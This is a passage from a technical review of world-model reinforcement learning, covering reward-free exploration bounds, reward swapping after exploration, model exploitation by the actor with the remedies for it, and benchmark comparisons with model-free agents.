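*InDRiVE* (2025) applies disagreement-based exploration to driving in the simulator CARLA. After exploration, its developers normally freeze the dynamics and the decoder and train only the reward head, the policy and the value function, which is nearly pure reward swapping. In InDRiVE's "zero-shot" test, however, the frozen exploration policy drives through a town it has never seen, and the developers compute driving scores only for evaluation. That policy never trains on a driving reward, whereas Plan2Explore's zero-shot actor trains on the new reward in imagination, so the two papers' zero-shot results are not comparable.

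*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026), the newest test of the idea, explores with DreamerV3. With a simulated walker, the resulting world model supported several reward functions zero-shot, as well or nearly as well as an agent trained with the task reward. This is better than Plan2Explore's 2020 result on the walker, but the 2026 experiment used readings from the body, such as joint positions, instead of images, so the agent did not have to find the joints in a picture.

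The researchers expected more difficulty in Craftax, an open-ended survival game in the style of Crafter, because it has no rich physics for the world model to exploit and an agent has to remember what happened earlier in the episode. For the few-shot experiments they kept only the world model and the recordings, and trained the actor, critic, reward head and continuation head from scratch, so no advantage could come from a policy that had already learned to move. DreamerV3 generally did better than decoder-free world models, which have no reconstruction loss, both with the simulated bodies and in Craftax. This is some evidence that decoder-free designs prepare an agent less well for new rewards, which the single-task scores of *R2-Dreamer* and similar agents do not measure.

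### Choosing where to explore

Plan2Explore chooses actions within one environment. A robot may encounter many environments, such as rooms of different sizes or slopes of different steepness, and a developer has to decide how much the robot practices in each. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (Rigter, Jiang and Posner, 2023) introduces an algorithm that automates this choice, called WAKER (Weighted Acquisition of Knowledge across Environments for Robustness).

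Before each episode, WAKER picks an environment at random with probability 0.2. Otherwise it favours environments where it estimates the world model's errors are largest. An exploration policy, by default Plan2Explore's, then collects an episode in the chosen environment. To update its error estimates, WAKER starts from recorded situations, simulates how they continue and measures the disagreement among an ensemble of dynamics models.

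The justification is a bound on regret, the gap between the return of the best policy in the real environment and the return of the policy that looks best in the world model. For every reward function R and every environment,

regret ≤ 4γ/(1 − γ)² · E[TV(T̂, T)].

T̂ is the learned dynamics and T the true one. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, and lies between 0 and 1. The expectation is over the states and actions that an exploration policy visits when it seeks out the largest errors. The reward does not appear on the right-hand side, so a model that is accurate wherever such a policy can go is good enough for every reward.

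The bound assumes that the agent can find the best policy inside its model for any reward it receives. It also assumes that the latent state retains enough to give every policy its correct value under every reward, which excludes the problem of the missing lamp. The multiplier is very large, reaching 39,600 at a discount of 0.99. If the reward per step is at most 1, the regret cannot exceed 100 anyway, so the bound adds information only if the average error is below about 0.0025. It is therefore more useful as a reason for the design than as a guarantee about a trained agent.

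The experiments give more direct support. Rigter and colleagues trained world models on a walker and a hopper moving over generated terrain, and on Clean Up and Car Clean Up, two domains where an agent pushes coloured blocks to goal locations. They then supplied reward functions, trained policies in imagination and tested each policy in 100 random environments. The table gives the average over the ten worst environments, because the aim was a model that works well in every environment.

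| Task | WAKER with Plan2Explore | Random environments with Plan2Explore | Random environments and random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up, sorting | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Car Clean Up, sorting | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Terrain Walker, walking | 818 | 749 | 224 |
| Terrain Hopper, hopping | 342 | 279 | 10 |

In all four rows, both choices helped, but the choice of actions made a larger difference than the choice of environments. Agents that practised only in the most complex environment did poorly, scoring 0.24 on the first task and 0.04 on the second, because their model learned little about the simpler environments. WAKER also helped in environments outside the training range. When Clean Up contained one more block than in any training environment, the average score over all environments and tasks was 0.53 with WAKER, compared with 0.33 when environments were chosen at random.

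### The price of being ready for every reward

Theorists can calculate exactly how much more experience an agent needs in tabular problems if the reward can be anything. In these problems, the environment has S separate states and A actions, each episode lasts H steps, and the agent keeps a table of what it has seen. Theorists measure experience as the number of episodes the agent needs to find a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best possible.

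Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues formalized this problem in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The agent explores without a reward and is then given any reward function, possibly one chosen to expose weaknesses in its data. They proved that the required number of episodes grows in proportion to S²A/ε², ignoring powers of H and logarithms. For a single reward known in advance, the rate is SA/ε², so preparing for every reward function multiplies the number of episodes by about S.

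For each state and each step of the episode, the agent sets up an artificial reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise, and uses an existing algorithm to learn policies that get there. It then collects data with policies drawn at random from all of these, estimates the transition probabilities, and plans in the resulting model for whatever reward function it is given. It can ignore states that no policy reaches often. If even the best policy reaches a state only once in a million episodes, a mistake there barely lowers the average total reward, whatever the reward function is.

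To see where the extra S comes from, imagine a hallway where pressing a button sends the agent to one of 100 rooms, each about 1% likely. The agent presses the button 10,000 times and counts its arrivals in each room.

If the reward is fixed in advance, for example as a number between 0 and 1 for each room, the agent needs to estimate only the average reward of a press. With 10,000 presses, the standard error of that average is at most 0.5/√10,000 = 0.005, however many rooms there are, because errors in the counts of individual rooms largely cancel out.

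Someone who chooses the reward after seeing the counts can keep the errors from cancelling by putting a reward of 1 in every room that came up more often than it should have, and 0 in the others. The typical error in each room's estimated probability is about 0.0008, which adds up to an overestimate of about 0.04 over the 50 or so overcounted rooms. Reducing that to 0.005 would take around 630,000 presses instead of 10,000. With 200 rooms it would take twice as many, while 10,000 would still be enough for the fixed reward.

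The proof of the lower bound uses a similar construction. One starting state leads to many final states with nearly equal probabilities, and the learner has to know all of these probabilities to act well under every reward. Jin and colleagues then place many copies of this state at the ends of a branching tree. Each copy adds another set of probabilities to learn, which gives the bound its second factor of S.

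### A list of possible rewards

Developers usually have some idea of which tasks could come up. *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and Singla, 2020) shows that an agent can prepare for N tasks with a number of episodes proportional to log(N) · SA/ε², again ignoring H. The agent doesn't need to know the rewards while it explores, as long as nobody tailors them to the errors in its data.

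The amount of data needed grows only logarithmically with the number of rewards because the probability of a misleading sample falls exponentially as the sample grows. For each reward on the list, there is a small chance that the agent's data happen to be misleading. With 1,000 rewards there are 1,000 such chances, so each must be about 1,000 times less likely to keep the overall risk the same, which takes only a modest increase in data.

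The table applies these formulas to an environment with 100 states and 4 actions. It leaves out constants, powers of H and the factor 1/ε², so only the ratios between its values are meaningful.

| Rewards the agent must be ready for | Formula | Result | Relative to one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One known task | SA | 400 | 1 |
| 1,000 preset tasks | SA · ln N | 2,763 | 6.9 |
| 1 million preset tasks | SA · ln N | 5,526 | 13.8 |
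| Any reward at all | S²A | 40,000 | 100 |

Preparing for every possible reward takes about 100 times as much data as preparing for a single task, while preparing for a list of 1,000 preset tasks takes about 7 times as much. The list would need e¹⁰⁰ tasks, roughly 10⁴³, before it required as much data as preparing for every reward. Jin and colleagues' lower bound relies on a set of rewards that grows exponentially with the number of states, S. A developer who can list the plausible tasks in advance therefore needs far less data, even if the list is very long.

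The factor of 7 may be too high. The exact upper bound adds log N to another logarithm that is present even for a single task. With 10 steps per episode, a million episodes and a permitted failure rate of 10%, that logarithm is about 24, so 1,000 tasks would raise the total by less than a third.

Jin and colleagues give the agent the reward function itself, but in Zhang and colleagues' setting the agent sees only sampled rewards attached to its recorded steps and has to estimate the function from them. In the example, the transition probabilities fill a table of 40,000 entries and each reward function fills one of 400, so with more than 100 tasks the agent has more numbers to learn about rewards than about the environment. Zhang and colleagues prove that the log N factor is unavoidable in this setting, and that no amount of exploration suffices for an unlimited number of tasks. Their proof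 uses an environment whose transitions the agent already knows, so even a perfect world model would not remove the difficulty.

The exploration algorithm UCBZero does not use a world model. It is a form of Q-learning that sets every reward to zero and adds a bonus for rarely tried actions. It passes its recorded experience on to later tasks, where a model-free learner can relabel it with a new reward. The theory therefore supports exploring without a reward, but it doesn't show that the agent must store the result as a model.

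### Tighter bounds in 2026

*Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) settled how the number of episodes needed to prepare for any reward depends on H when the dynamics can change from one step of the episode to the next. The agent needs on the order of H³S²A/ε² episodes. A 2021 algorithm by Ménard and colleagues already achieved this, and Ridel and Cohen proved that no algorithm can do substantially better. In their proof, the agent can wait in the starting state and is rewarded only if it leaves at a particular step. Since the transitions differ at each step, the agent has to learn a separate set of probabilities for every possible departure time.

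Two of the three factors of H come from how the bound measures accuracy. If the reward at each step can be as high as 1, the total return can reach H, and an error of ε is small by comparison. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Du and Ji, 2020) limits the total return to 1 and keeps the dynamics the same at every step. The requirement is then about S²A/ε² and grows only logarithmically with H. General preparation therefore needs so much data because of the number of states, not the length of the episodes.

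For a preset class of rewards whose size is polynomial in S, A and H, Ridel and Cohen's algorithm needs about

H³SA/ε² + H⁴S²A/ε

episodes. The first term is the best possible, the same as for a single known reward. The second shrinks in importance as ε becomes smaller. An algorithm from 2024 had the same first term, but its second was H⁶S⁴A⁴/ε, which is enormous. With 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, that algorithm reaches the optimal rate only when ε is below about 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹. For the new one the threshold is 0.001.

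That is a big improvement, but 0.001 is still a strict standard when returns can reach 10. The next table compares the two requirements at different accuracies for the same environment, omitting constants and logarithms.

| ε | Episodes, preset class | Episodes, any reward | Saving from the preset class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.0 × 10⁹ | 4.0 × 10⁹ | none |
| 0.01 | 4.4 × 10¹⁰ | 4.0 × 10¹¹ | 9 times |
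| 0.001 | 8.0 × 10¹¹ | 4.0 × 10¹³ | 50 times |

At an accuracy of 1% of the maximum return, which would satisfy most developers, knowing the class in advance gives no advantage under this guarantee. The full factor of 100 appears only as ε approaches zero. This may be a limit of the current proofs rather than of the problem, and Ridel and Cohen note that a gap remains at low accuracy.

Ridel and Cohen's method resembles Plan2Explore in outline. Jin and colleagues' agent needed a separate training run for every state and step, but this one runs a single learning algorithm throughout. Its reward for each action in each state at each step is 1/(c + n), where n is the number of times the agent has tried that action there and c is a constant. Like the disagreement reward in Plan2Explore, this reward shrinks as data accumulate. When the real reward arrives, Ridel and Cohen's planner subtracts a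 penalty wherever the data are thin, which discourages it from choosing plans that look good only because the model is uncertain. Plan2Explore's second phase has no such penalty, so its new actor can train on imagined trajectories in regions the agent barely explored.

### From tables to neural networks

None of these formulas predicts how much experience Plan2Explore or WAKER needs. A tabular agent learns nothing about one state from visiting another, so S counts every situation that differs in any way. A 64 × 64 colour image with 256 brightness levels per channel can take 256¹²²⁸⁸ different values, which would make S²A enormous. Neural networks can learn from a few million steps because they treat similar images alike, so a simulated cheetah that has run over one stretch of ground doesn't need to practise on the next.

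This kind of generalisation can also fail, and the tabular theory does not predict when. *Before We Adapt* (2026) tested it in Four Rooms, the grid world that Grimm and colleagues used. The researchers trained a Dyna-Q agent and TD-MPC, the predecessor of TD-MPC2, in one room, froze their models and measured how well they predicted single steps in the other rooms, where the rules of movement were the same. The size of the errors depended strongly on the form of the agents' observations. An agent whose representation captures the rule "a step left moves you one cell left" can reuse it in every room, whereas one that memorises positions has to visit every position. Coverage for a neural network therefore depends on both the data and the representation, and the number of episodes measures only the data.

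The theory also leaves out several ways a deep agent can fail even with good coverage. The tabular agent observes the true state, so no encoder can discard a detail such as a lamp. Its planner finds a nearly optimal policy for the estimated model, whereas an actor trained in imagination may settle on a worse one. The agent in Jin and colleagues' setting also receives the exact reward function, while Plan2Explore fits a reward head to labels and relies on its predictions in states the labels don't cover.

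No exploration method, tabular or deep, can record states that its policy never reaches. In Jin and colleagues' tabular setting this is harmless, because a state that no policy can reach doesn't affect any task. A deep agent, however, often misses reachable states because it lacks the skill to get to them. A competent walker easily reaches the states that Quadruped Walk depends on, as Dreamer's score of 921 shows, but an agent that has not learned to control four legs may rarely enter them. Its data then lack the states that the task needs.

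## What goes wrong when a new reward is attached to an old model?

Even after wide exploration, a new reward can fail because the latent state omits information the reward depends on, the reward estimate is wrong where labels are missing, or the actor exploits errors in the world model. Researchers have tested fixes for all three problems, with mixed results.

### Rewards the latent state can't express

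Dreamer needs a new reward head even when the developer knows the new reward exactly. Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, let the developer write the reward as a rule instead. They start from DreamerV3 and add a small network that predicts a few named properties, called symbols, from the latent state. The reward depends only on those symbols:

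p(r | h, z) = Σₛ p(r | s) · p(s | h, z).

The network learns p(s | h, z), the probability of each combination of symbols, and the developer supplies the rule p(r | s). Suppose the symbols are the agent's column and row in a grid, and the reward is 1 for reaching a goal cell. If the network gives the goal's column a probability of 0.9 and its row 0.8, the predicted reward is 0.72. The developer can move the goal by changing its two coordinates in the rule. The continuation head has the same structure, so the developer can replace the rule for ending episodes just as easily. The agent needs to know which way it faces to choose between turning and walking, but this doesn't affect the reward, so it can stay in the ordinary latent state instead of being a symbol.

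Tamassia and colleagues trained agents on two grid worlds and two 3D environments, each with four rooms, and on a version of Sokoban in which the agent pushes three boxes to target positions. In the four-room environments, the goal was in the top-right room during training and in the bottom-left room during testing. In Sokoban, they moved the targets for the test. They ran a tree search in the learned model with the new reward rule and no further training. An agent that had seen the true symbols throughout training succeeded in 75.6% of test episodes, and one that had seen them only at a few possible goal positions succeeded in 69.6%. The same search with a perfect simulator succeeded in 79.3%, so most failures came from the search, which had no value function to guide it towards distant goals. In the larger 3D environment, the fully supervised agent solved eight of nine episodes that started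 near the goal and none of the nine that started farthest away.

A second test retrained the actor and critic in imagination. The fully supervised agents adapted almost immediately to all five new tasks. DreamerV3 failed on every task after the reward swap that its design suggests, from relabelling the recordings to retraining the actor and critic. When Tamassia and colleagues also let the whole world model train, DreamerV3 succeeded only in the smaller grid.

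This is direct evidence against assuming that the procedure works, though the test conditions were difficult for Dreamer. DreamerV3 had not learned the original task reliably in the larger grid or in Sokoban, so its world model was probably poor there from the start. The agents also earned a reward only on success, which left few positive examples for training a new reward head. But a neurosymbolic agent that also relied on relabelled recordings, and never saw the true symbols, adapted in four of the five cases. Predicting the reward from only a few variables seems to help even when the network isn't given their meanings.

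When rewards are written as rules over a fixed set of symbols, a new reward can refer only to those symbols. In Sokoban the symbols are the positions of the boxes, so no rule can reward the player for standing in a particular square, even if the latent state records where the player is. The network can also predict the wrong symbols. If the agent sees true symbols only at a few positions, the network may learn to assign every other position to one of those, and it would then predict a new reward in the wrong places. Tamassia and colleagues add a loss term that discourages such overconfident predictions.

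In *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) train an agent, MIST-WM, to learn which properties a task needs, so the developer doesn't have to name them. MIST-WM learns a mask over Dreamer's latent state, a set of weights between 0 and 1 that suppresses the parts the task doesn't need. One loss term favours masks from which the agent can still predict the reward, and another favours small masks that keep information about the task description. The actor and critic receive only the masked state. For each new task, the researchers add 32 numbers to a latent state of 256 or 512, finetune the encoder and learn a new mask.

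Feng and colleagues tested what the latent state contained by training small networks to predict from it the true properties of a simulated scene in which a robot stacks cubes. The table gives R², the share of each property's variation that these networks explained. The last column gives R² for DINO-WM.

| Property | MIST-WM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|
| Cube position | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Cube mass | 0.96 | 0.61 |
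| Cube orientation | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| Gripper position | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Gripper orientation | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Gripper opening | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Cube size | 0.02 | 0.76 |

MIST-WM's latent state captures a cube's mass but not its size, so a reward for stacking the heaviest cube at the bottom should work, while a reward for putting the smallest cube on top would probably fail. Feng and colleagues attribute the loss of size to the agent's actions being unable to change it. DINO-WM's general-purpose encoder kept size because it wasn't trained for this task. Data coverage also matters. A cube's mass isn't visible in an image, so the agent has to push or lift the cube, and with data from random actions the R² for mass was only 0.03.

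Compact states did help on new tasks that reused familiar properties. In ablations by Feng and colleagues, removing the mask hurt performance on new tasks more than removing either of the other loss terms they tested. A small latent state therefore suits a developer who expects related tasks and can collect more data for each one (230,000 environment steps per new Meta-World task), but not one who wants to change the reward without collecting any.

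### Rewards that are wrong away from their labels

Even if the latent state contains all the information needed to predict the new reward, the reward head learns from a limited set of labelled examples and can be wrong about situations unlike them. If it overrates such a situation, retraining teaches the actor to go there. Testing the head on held-out recordings may not reveal the error, because those recordings come from the old behaviour and may not include that situation.

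One fix is to replace the reward head with a model trained on much broader data. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model, to judge from an imagined video whether the robot completed a written instruction, so a developer can change the reward by changing the instruction.

RAW-Dream, a system by Wang and colleagues, improves a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot commands. Its world model is a video generator adapted to predict the effects of robot actions. The world model was trained on recordings of a robot policy, with random noise added to its actions, on the 90 tasks of the simulated benchmark LIBERO-90. The test used four other suites of ten tasks each (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long), none of which the world model had seen. The policy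 first learned from one demonstration per task. It then practised in the frozen world model in groups of eight attempts, and the training rule made the actions of successful attempts more likely. The judge assessed each video five times, and an attempt counted as successful if at least four of the answers were "success".

The table gives success rates in per cent. The two online agents practised in the real simulator and received the true reward.

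| Suite | After one demonstration | Frozen world model | Online, about 500 episodes | Online, about 2,500 episodes | World model finetuned on 500 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 54.6 | 65.8 | 58.4 | 68.8 | 82.0 |
| Object | 46.4 | 47.2 | 60.2 | 78.8 | 79.8 |
| Goal | 52.2 | 60.2 | 55.2 | 65.2 | 63.4 |
| Long | 20.2 | 35.8 | 17.6 | 22.4 | 38.6 |
| Average | 43.4 | 52.3 | 47.9 | 58.8 | 66.0 |

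Training in the frozen world model beat short online training by 52.3% to 47.9%, without any rollouts from the new tasks. But short online training is a weak baseline, because its 512 episodes allowed only one policy update, while policies trained in the world model received 50, or 20 on Object. Longer online training did better than the frozen model on average, and finetuning the world model on 500 episodes did better still.

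Object, one of the two weakest suites with the frozen world model, introduces items the model had never seen, and the model's predicted videos were much less realistic there than in the other suites. As Wang and colleagues gave the model more data from Object, the gain over the starting policy rose from 0.8 to 33.4 points.

The judge was the weak part on the Goal suite. Wang and colleagues checked it against the true outcomes of about 10,000 real recordings per suite. On Goal it recognised only 24.5% of the successes, and 61.1% of the videos it labelled as successes were real ones. Even with the finetuned world model, the policy gained just 11.2 points, the smallest gain of the four suites. But the judge can't fully explain this, since long online training with the true reward also produced a much smaller gain on Goal (13.0 points) than on Object (32.4).

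The ablations compare the judge with a video classifier trained on the same ten demonstrations per suite as the policy, and with Robometer, a reward model trained on a large robot dataset that includes the test suites. The table gives average success rates, starting from 43.4%.

| Judge | Frozen world model | World model that also saw the ten demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL with replay check | 52.3 | 57.1 |
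| Qwen3-VL alone | 49.4 | 54.5 |
| Robometer | 50.6 | 53.2 |
| Classifier from ten demonstrations | 31.7 | 40.0 |

Practising with the classifier made the policy worse. The classifier had seen only expert demonstrations, but the imagined videos contained clumsy, imperfect attempts. At the initial threshold of 0.9, it accepted almost no attempt as a success. Its developers lowered the threshold to 0.5, but the policy still got worse. A small reward head fitted to a few labels from a new task carries the same risk. The general judge, which had not trained on the suites, did about as well as Robometer.

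The replay check guards against successes that exist only in the imagined video. When the judge reports a success, the world model repeats the same actions with fresh random noise and the judge evaluates the new video. If the verdict changes, the attempt no longer counts in the update. The check added 2.6 to 2.9 points on average and 5 to 6 on Long, where prediction errors have the most time to build up. It can't catch an error that appears in both videos. It also doesn't recheck reported failures, so it can't recover the three quarters of successes that the judge missed on Goal.

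The method also worked on a physical robot arm, using about four hours of undirected practice data for the world model and three demonstrations per task. On four new tasks, the policy succeeded in 60 of 120 trials before training in imagination and 86 after.

### Errors in the world model that pay

A correct reward can still produce bad behaviour if the world model is wrong. In 2018, researchers trained an agent to play a level of the shooter game *Doom* entirely inside its own world model. The agent earned one point for every time step it survived the monsters' fireballs. In some early runs, it found ways of moving that kept the imagined monsters from ever firing or put out fireballs as they formed, but these movements don't have the same effect in the real game.

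Raising a setting called the temperature makes the model's predictions more random. The table gives the average survival time of agents trained at each temperature.

| Temperature | Score in the world model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the agent scored almost perfectly in the imagined game but slightly below random play (210) in the real one. Raising the temperature made the imagined game more random, so tricks that worked only there became unreliable, but too much randomness made that game too hard to learn from. Scores in the world model did not show which temperature was best, so the developers had to test the agents in the real game to find it.

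Optimisation favours plans whose value the model overestimates, even when the model's errors are rare and unbiased. Suppose an agent compares 1,000 plans that are all truly worth 5, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 8.2, and the agent will choose that plan because of the error.

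A new reward makes the actor more likely to exploit errors in the world model. An agent that trains in its environment eventually tries the behaviour that the model overrated, and the poor result enters its training data. An actor that retrains only on old recordings gets no such correction, and the new reward leads it to parts of the model that the old task never tested. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes the same problem for robot policies: a fixed simulator fails most often in states that a changed policy visits. World-VLA-Loop, one of the systems it covers, therefore also trains the world model on the updated policy's attempts.

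*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a world model as exploitable, for a given reward and set of policies, if it ranks one policy above another while the real environment ranks them the other way round. If the set includes every policy, even those that change over time, the only models that aren't exploitable are those that rank all policies correctly or give them all the same value. The paper extends the result to smaller sets and finds that even for a finite set, an imperfect model that isn't exploitable may not exist.

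Whether a model is exploitable depends on the reward, so a new reward can make a previously unexploitable model exploitable. For example, the Four Rooms model with impossible diagonal moves was unexploitable under its original reward but might not be under another. The theorem doesn't measure how much the agent loses. One pair of policies ranked in the wrong order makes a model exploitable, even if the difference is tiny and no training run would find it. The paper also defines a looser version of unexploitability that allows some tolerance, and derives a planning horizon within which a model can meet it.

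### Penalties, short rollouts and repairs

Deep agents can use the same defence as Ridel and Cohen's planner, which subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the predicted reward:

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ · u(s, a).

Here u measures how unsure the model is, for instance by how much several networks disagree, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 2, a plan with a predicted reward of 10 and an uncertainty of 3 scores 4, while a familiar plan with a predicted reward of 5 and an uncertainty of 0.2 scores 4.6, so the agent chooses the familiar plan. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) point out in *RENEW* that such caution limits generalisation. The problem is worst after a reward swap, because the states that matter for the new task are often the ones with the least data. A strong penalty can then keep the agent close to its behaviour under the old reward.

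Developers also keep imagined trajectories short. The survey *World Models* (2026) explains that small one-step errors accumulate over a rollout and a policy can adapt to the model's flaws. If every imagined step had a 1% chance of going wrong, 14% of 15-step rollouts would contain an error, and 63% of 100-step rollouts would. Dreamer's 15-step rollouts start from recorded states, which limits the accumulated error, but the critic still has to estimate most of the return. Retraining the critic after a reward swap doesn't fully remove the problem, because the critic bases each estimate on its estimates for later states, so a false reward in one state affects the estimates for states many steps earlier.

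Replanning after every action also helps, because the agent sees the true state before it commits to the next step. Spieler and Behnke compared predicted and actual returns on the Acrobot Swingup task, using three seeds and ten episodes per seed, and found small differences. They suggest that the short horizon and constant replanning explain why the differences were small. They used the reward the model had trained on, so the result doesn't show how large the gap would be with a new reward.

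RENEW repairs the model itself, using judgments about which of two imagined trajectories is physically more plausible. The probability that a judge prefers trajectory σ⁰ to σ¹ is

P(σ⁰ ≻ σ¹) = logistic(ℓ(σ⁰) − ℓ(σ¹)),

where ℓ(σ) is the log-probability that the world model gives to the trajectory. Training on the judgments makes implausible transitions less likely in the model. To save effort, RENEW asks mostly about trajectories from states where several networks disagree.

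People's judgments of imagined trajectories depend on the question they are asked. Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe a maze in which one imagined trajectory reaches the goal in three steps by passing through a wall, while another takes seven steps around it. Someone asked which trajectory is better at the task may pick the first and so reward the model's error, but someone asked which is more realistic will reject it. If an agent's dynamics and reward are separate, it can use answers about realism to train the dynamics and answers about the task to train the reward.

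With 1,600 labels, RENEW raised the share of correctly predicted transitions in 10 × 10 mazes from 87.6% to 97.2%, while asking about trajectories from randomly chosen states reached 93.2%. In 20 × 20 mazes the gap was smaller, with 94.9% for RENEW and 93.2% for random states. A program that knew the true dynamics provided the labels, so the experiments don't show how well human judges would do. The maze test measured prediction errors and uncertainty, but not whether a policy trained in the repaired model performed better.

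### What a developer can inspect

A separate reward lets a developer see what the agent is supposed to pursue. The objective is a readable rule in a neurosymbolic world model and a sentence in RAW-Dream. But the rule depends on a network that may get the symbols wrong, and the sentence doesn't specify what the judge will accept as success. Dreamer's reward head is itself a network, so the developer has to test it on chosen states to find out what it rewards.

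The actor is harder to inspect. It learns from imagined returns, and errors in the model or the critic, or too little training, can lead it to act in ways the reward doesn't favour. Nobody could have predicted the *Doom* agent's tricks from its reward, though the reward was simple, fully known and correct. A planner stays closer to the stated objective because it applies the reward directly to predicted outcomes. A developer can inspect those predictions if the model can turn them into images or symbols, but they may still be wrong.

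A developer can check a retrained actor by running it in the real environment, scoring its behaviour with the stated reward rule and comparing that score with the return it earned in imagination. The *Doom* agent at the lowest temperature scored 193 in the real environment and 2,086 in imagination. If the rule is known to be right, a gap that large suggests a problem with the world model or the training. The check requires some of the real interaction that reward swapping was meant to avoid, and it covers only the situations that the developer thinks to test.

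## On one fixed task, do world-model agents beat model-free agents?

When experience is hard to collect, the best world-model agents are among the strongest available, but recent model-free agents match them on many tasks. When a simulator can generate plentiful experience quickly, model-free agents usually reach a good policy sooner. Several of the strongest model-free agents now train on a predictive auxiliary loss, so they learn to predict what follows from an action, but they never use these predictions to plan or to generate experience.

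### What a fair comparison holds constant

Benchmarks normally fix the number of interaction steps. Comparisons still need care, because agents often repeat each action for several frames. For example, 100,000 steps of an Atari game are 400,000 frames, and 500,000 steps in the DeepMind Control Suite are a million frames.

Agents trained for the same number of environment steps can use very different amounts of computation. An agent can learn more from each step by using a larger network or by training on the same recordings more often, so comparing agents at equal steps favours those that use more computation. Wall-clock time captures some of this difference, but it also depends on hardware and code quality. Tuning effort is the hardest to equalise, because developers may tune their own agent for months and then run its rivals with published default settings.

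The time saved by needing fewer steps depends on how quickly the agent can collect them. Suppose one agent needs 500,000 steps for a task and another needs 57% fewer. On a physical robot that acts 20 times a second, the second agent saves about four hours out of seven. In a simulator that produces 100,000 steps a second, it saves less than three seconds, and an extra minute of training would outweigh that.

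The result can reverse depending on who runs the comparison. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) and *From Observations to Events* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) report scores for the same three agents, learning from images for 500,000 steps. The table averages the ten control tasks that appear in both papers. DrQ-v2 is a model-free agent that learns from randomly shifted copies of its images and predicts nothing about the future.

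| Agent | Fujimoto and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 (model-free) | 529 | 486 |
| TD-MPC2 | 467 | 559 |
| DreamerV3 | 468 | 606 |

DrQ-v2 comes first in one column and last in the other. DreamerV3's two averages differ by 138 points, more than the 118 points by which Peng and colleagues' own agent beat it. A small lead in a single paper is therefore weak evidence, especially when the leading agent is the paper's own.

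### Atari after two hours of play

The Atari 100k benchmark gives an agent 100,000 steps in each of 26 games. Scores are scaled so that random play is 0 and a human player is 1. A few games dominate the mean, so researchers also report the interquartile mean (IQM), which averages only the middle half of the results.

Peng and colleagues add a loss that trains existing world models to predict events, such as a patch of pixels changing abruptly. Adding this loss to Simulus, a recent world model that outscores DreamerV3, produces EASimulus. *NASDAQ* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compares DreamerV3 with model-free agents, including the paper's own agent, also called NASDAQ, and Fujimoto and colleagues' MR.Q. The table also includes two agents that neither team tested: BBF, a model-free agent from 2023, and EfficientZero V2, a 2024 descendant of MuZero that searches with its model.

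| Agent | Design | Mean | Median | IQM | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero V2 | Search in a learned model | 2.43 | 1.29 | – | Its developers |
| BBF | Model-free, predictive loss | 2.25 | 0.92 | 1.05 | Its developers |
| EASimulus | Imagination training | 1.82 | 0.77 | 1.00 | Peng and colleagues |
| Simulus | Imagination training | 1.61 | 0.74 | 0.91 | Peng and colleagues |
| DreamerV3 | Imagination training | 1.25 | 0.49 | 0.54 | Liu and colleagues |
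| DreamerV3 | Imagination training | 1.15 | 0.58 | 0.52 | Peng and colleagues |
| NASDAQ | Model-free, predictive loss | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.42 | Liu and colleagues |
| MR.Q | Model-free, predictive loss | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.41 | Liu and colleagues |

Peng and colleagues describe EASimulus as the first model-based agent with a superhuman IQM. Their comparison deliberately excludes agents that search, and it also omits BBF, which had passed human level on IQM three years earlier. The 26 games contribute very unequally to EASimulus's mean score of 1.82. *Breakout* alone contributes 0.31 points, because EASimulus scored 236.5 on it against a human reference of 30.5. EASimulus beat the human reference in 12 of the 26 games, as had Simulus, which lacks the event loss.

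World-model agents clearly beat most model-free agents here, but BBF is a large exception. It shows that an agent can reach this level without planning in a model or learning from imagined experience. It doesn't show that prediction is unnecessary, because BBF is one of the model-free agents that shape their latent state by predicting future latent states.

DreamerV3's lead over NASDAQ and MR.Q is confounded by model size. Liu and colleagues note that DreamerV3 used about 200 million parameters on this benchmark, roughly 40 times as many as NASDAQ.

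### Continuous control with little data

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the world-model agent TD-MPC2 (2023) outperformed DreamerV3 and the model-free agent SAC on all four benchmarks in a set of 104 tasks, using a single configuration with no tuning per task. But SAC dates from 2018 and normally uses small networks. In 2024 BRO and SimBa, two model-free agents with no predictive loss, showed how much small networks had held SAC back. BRO enlarged the value network and regularised it heavily, and its developers reported near-optimal policies on the Dog and Humanoid tasks, which model-free agents had largely failed to learn. SimBa normalised its inputs and changed the network's architecture so that it could grow without becoming unstable.

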